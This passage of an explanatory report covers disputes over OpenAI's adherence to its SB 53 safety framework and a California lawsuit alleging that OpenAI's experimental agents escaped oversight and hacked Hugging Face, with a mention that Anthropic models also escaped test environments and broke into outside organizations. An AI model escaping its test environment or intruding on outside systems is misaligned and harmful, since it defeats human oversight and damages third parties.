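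OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

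Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company be honest and follow a plan that it chooses itself and may change. OpenAI may have always intended its reading, but it wrote the framework and could have corrected the text before releasing the model. If a company can interpret an unclear promise in its own favor on release day, the duty to follow a framework loses much of its value.

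The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, so the claim remains an allegation.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta counted 80 known incidents and noted that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

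If Bonta can prove this, it will be stronger evidence of a gap between OpenAI's words and conduct than its opposition to any bill. A company can oppose a bill in good faith, but inadequate precautions against a danger it had publicly described are harder to excuse. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His claim has some support, since Engadget reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped their test environments and broken into three outside organizations.

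The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that is unlawful under other statutes.
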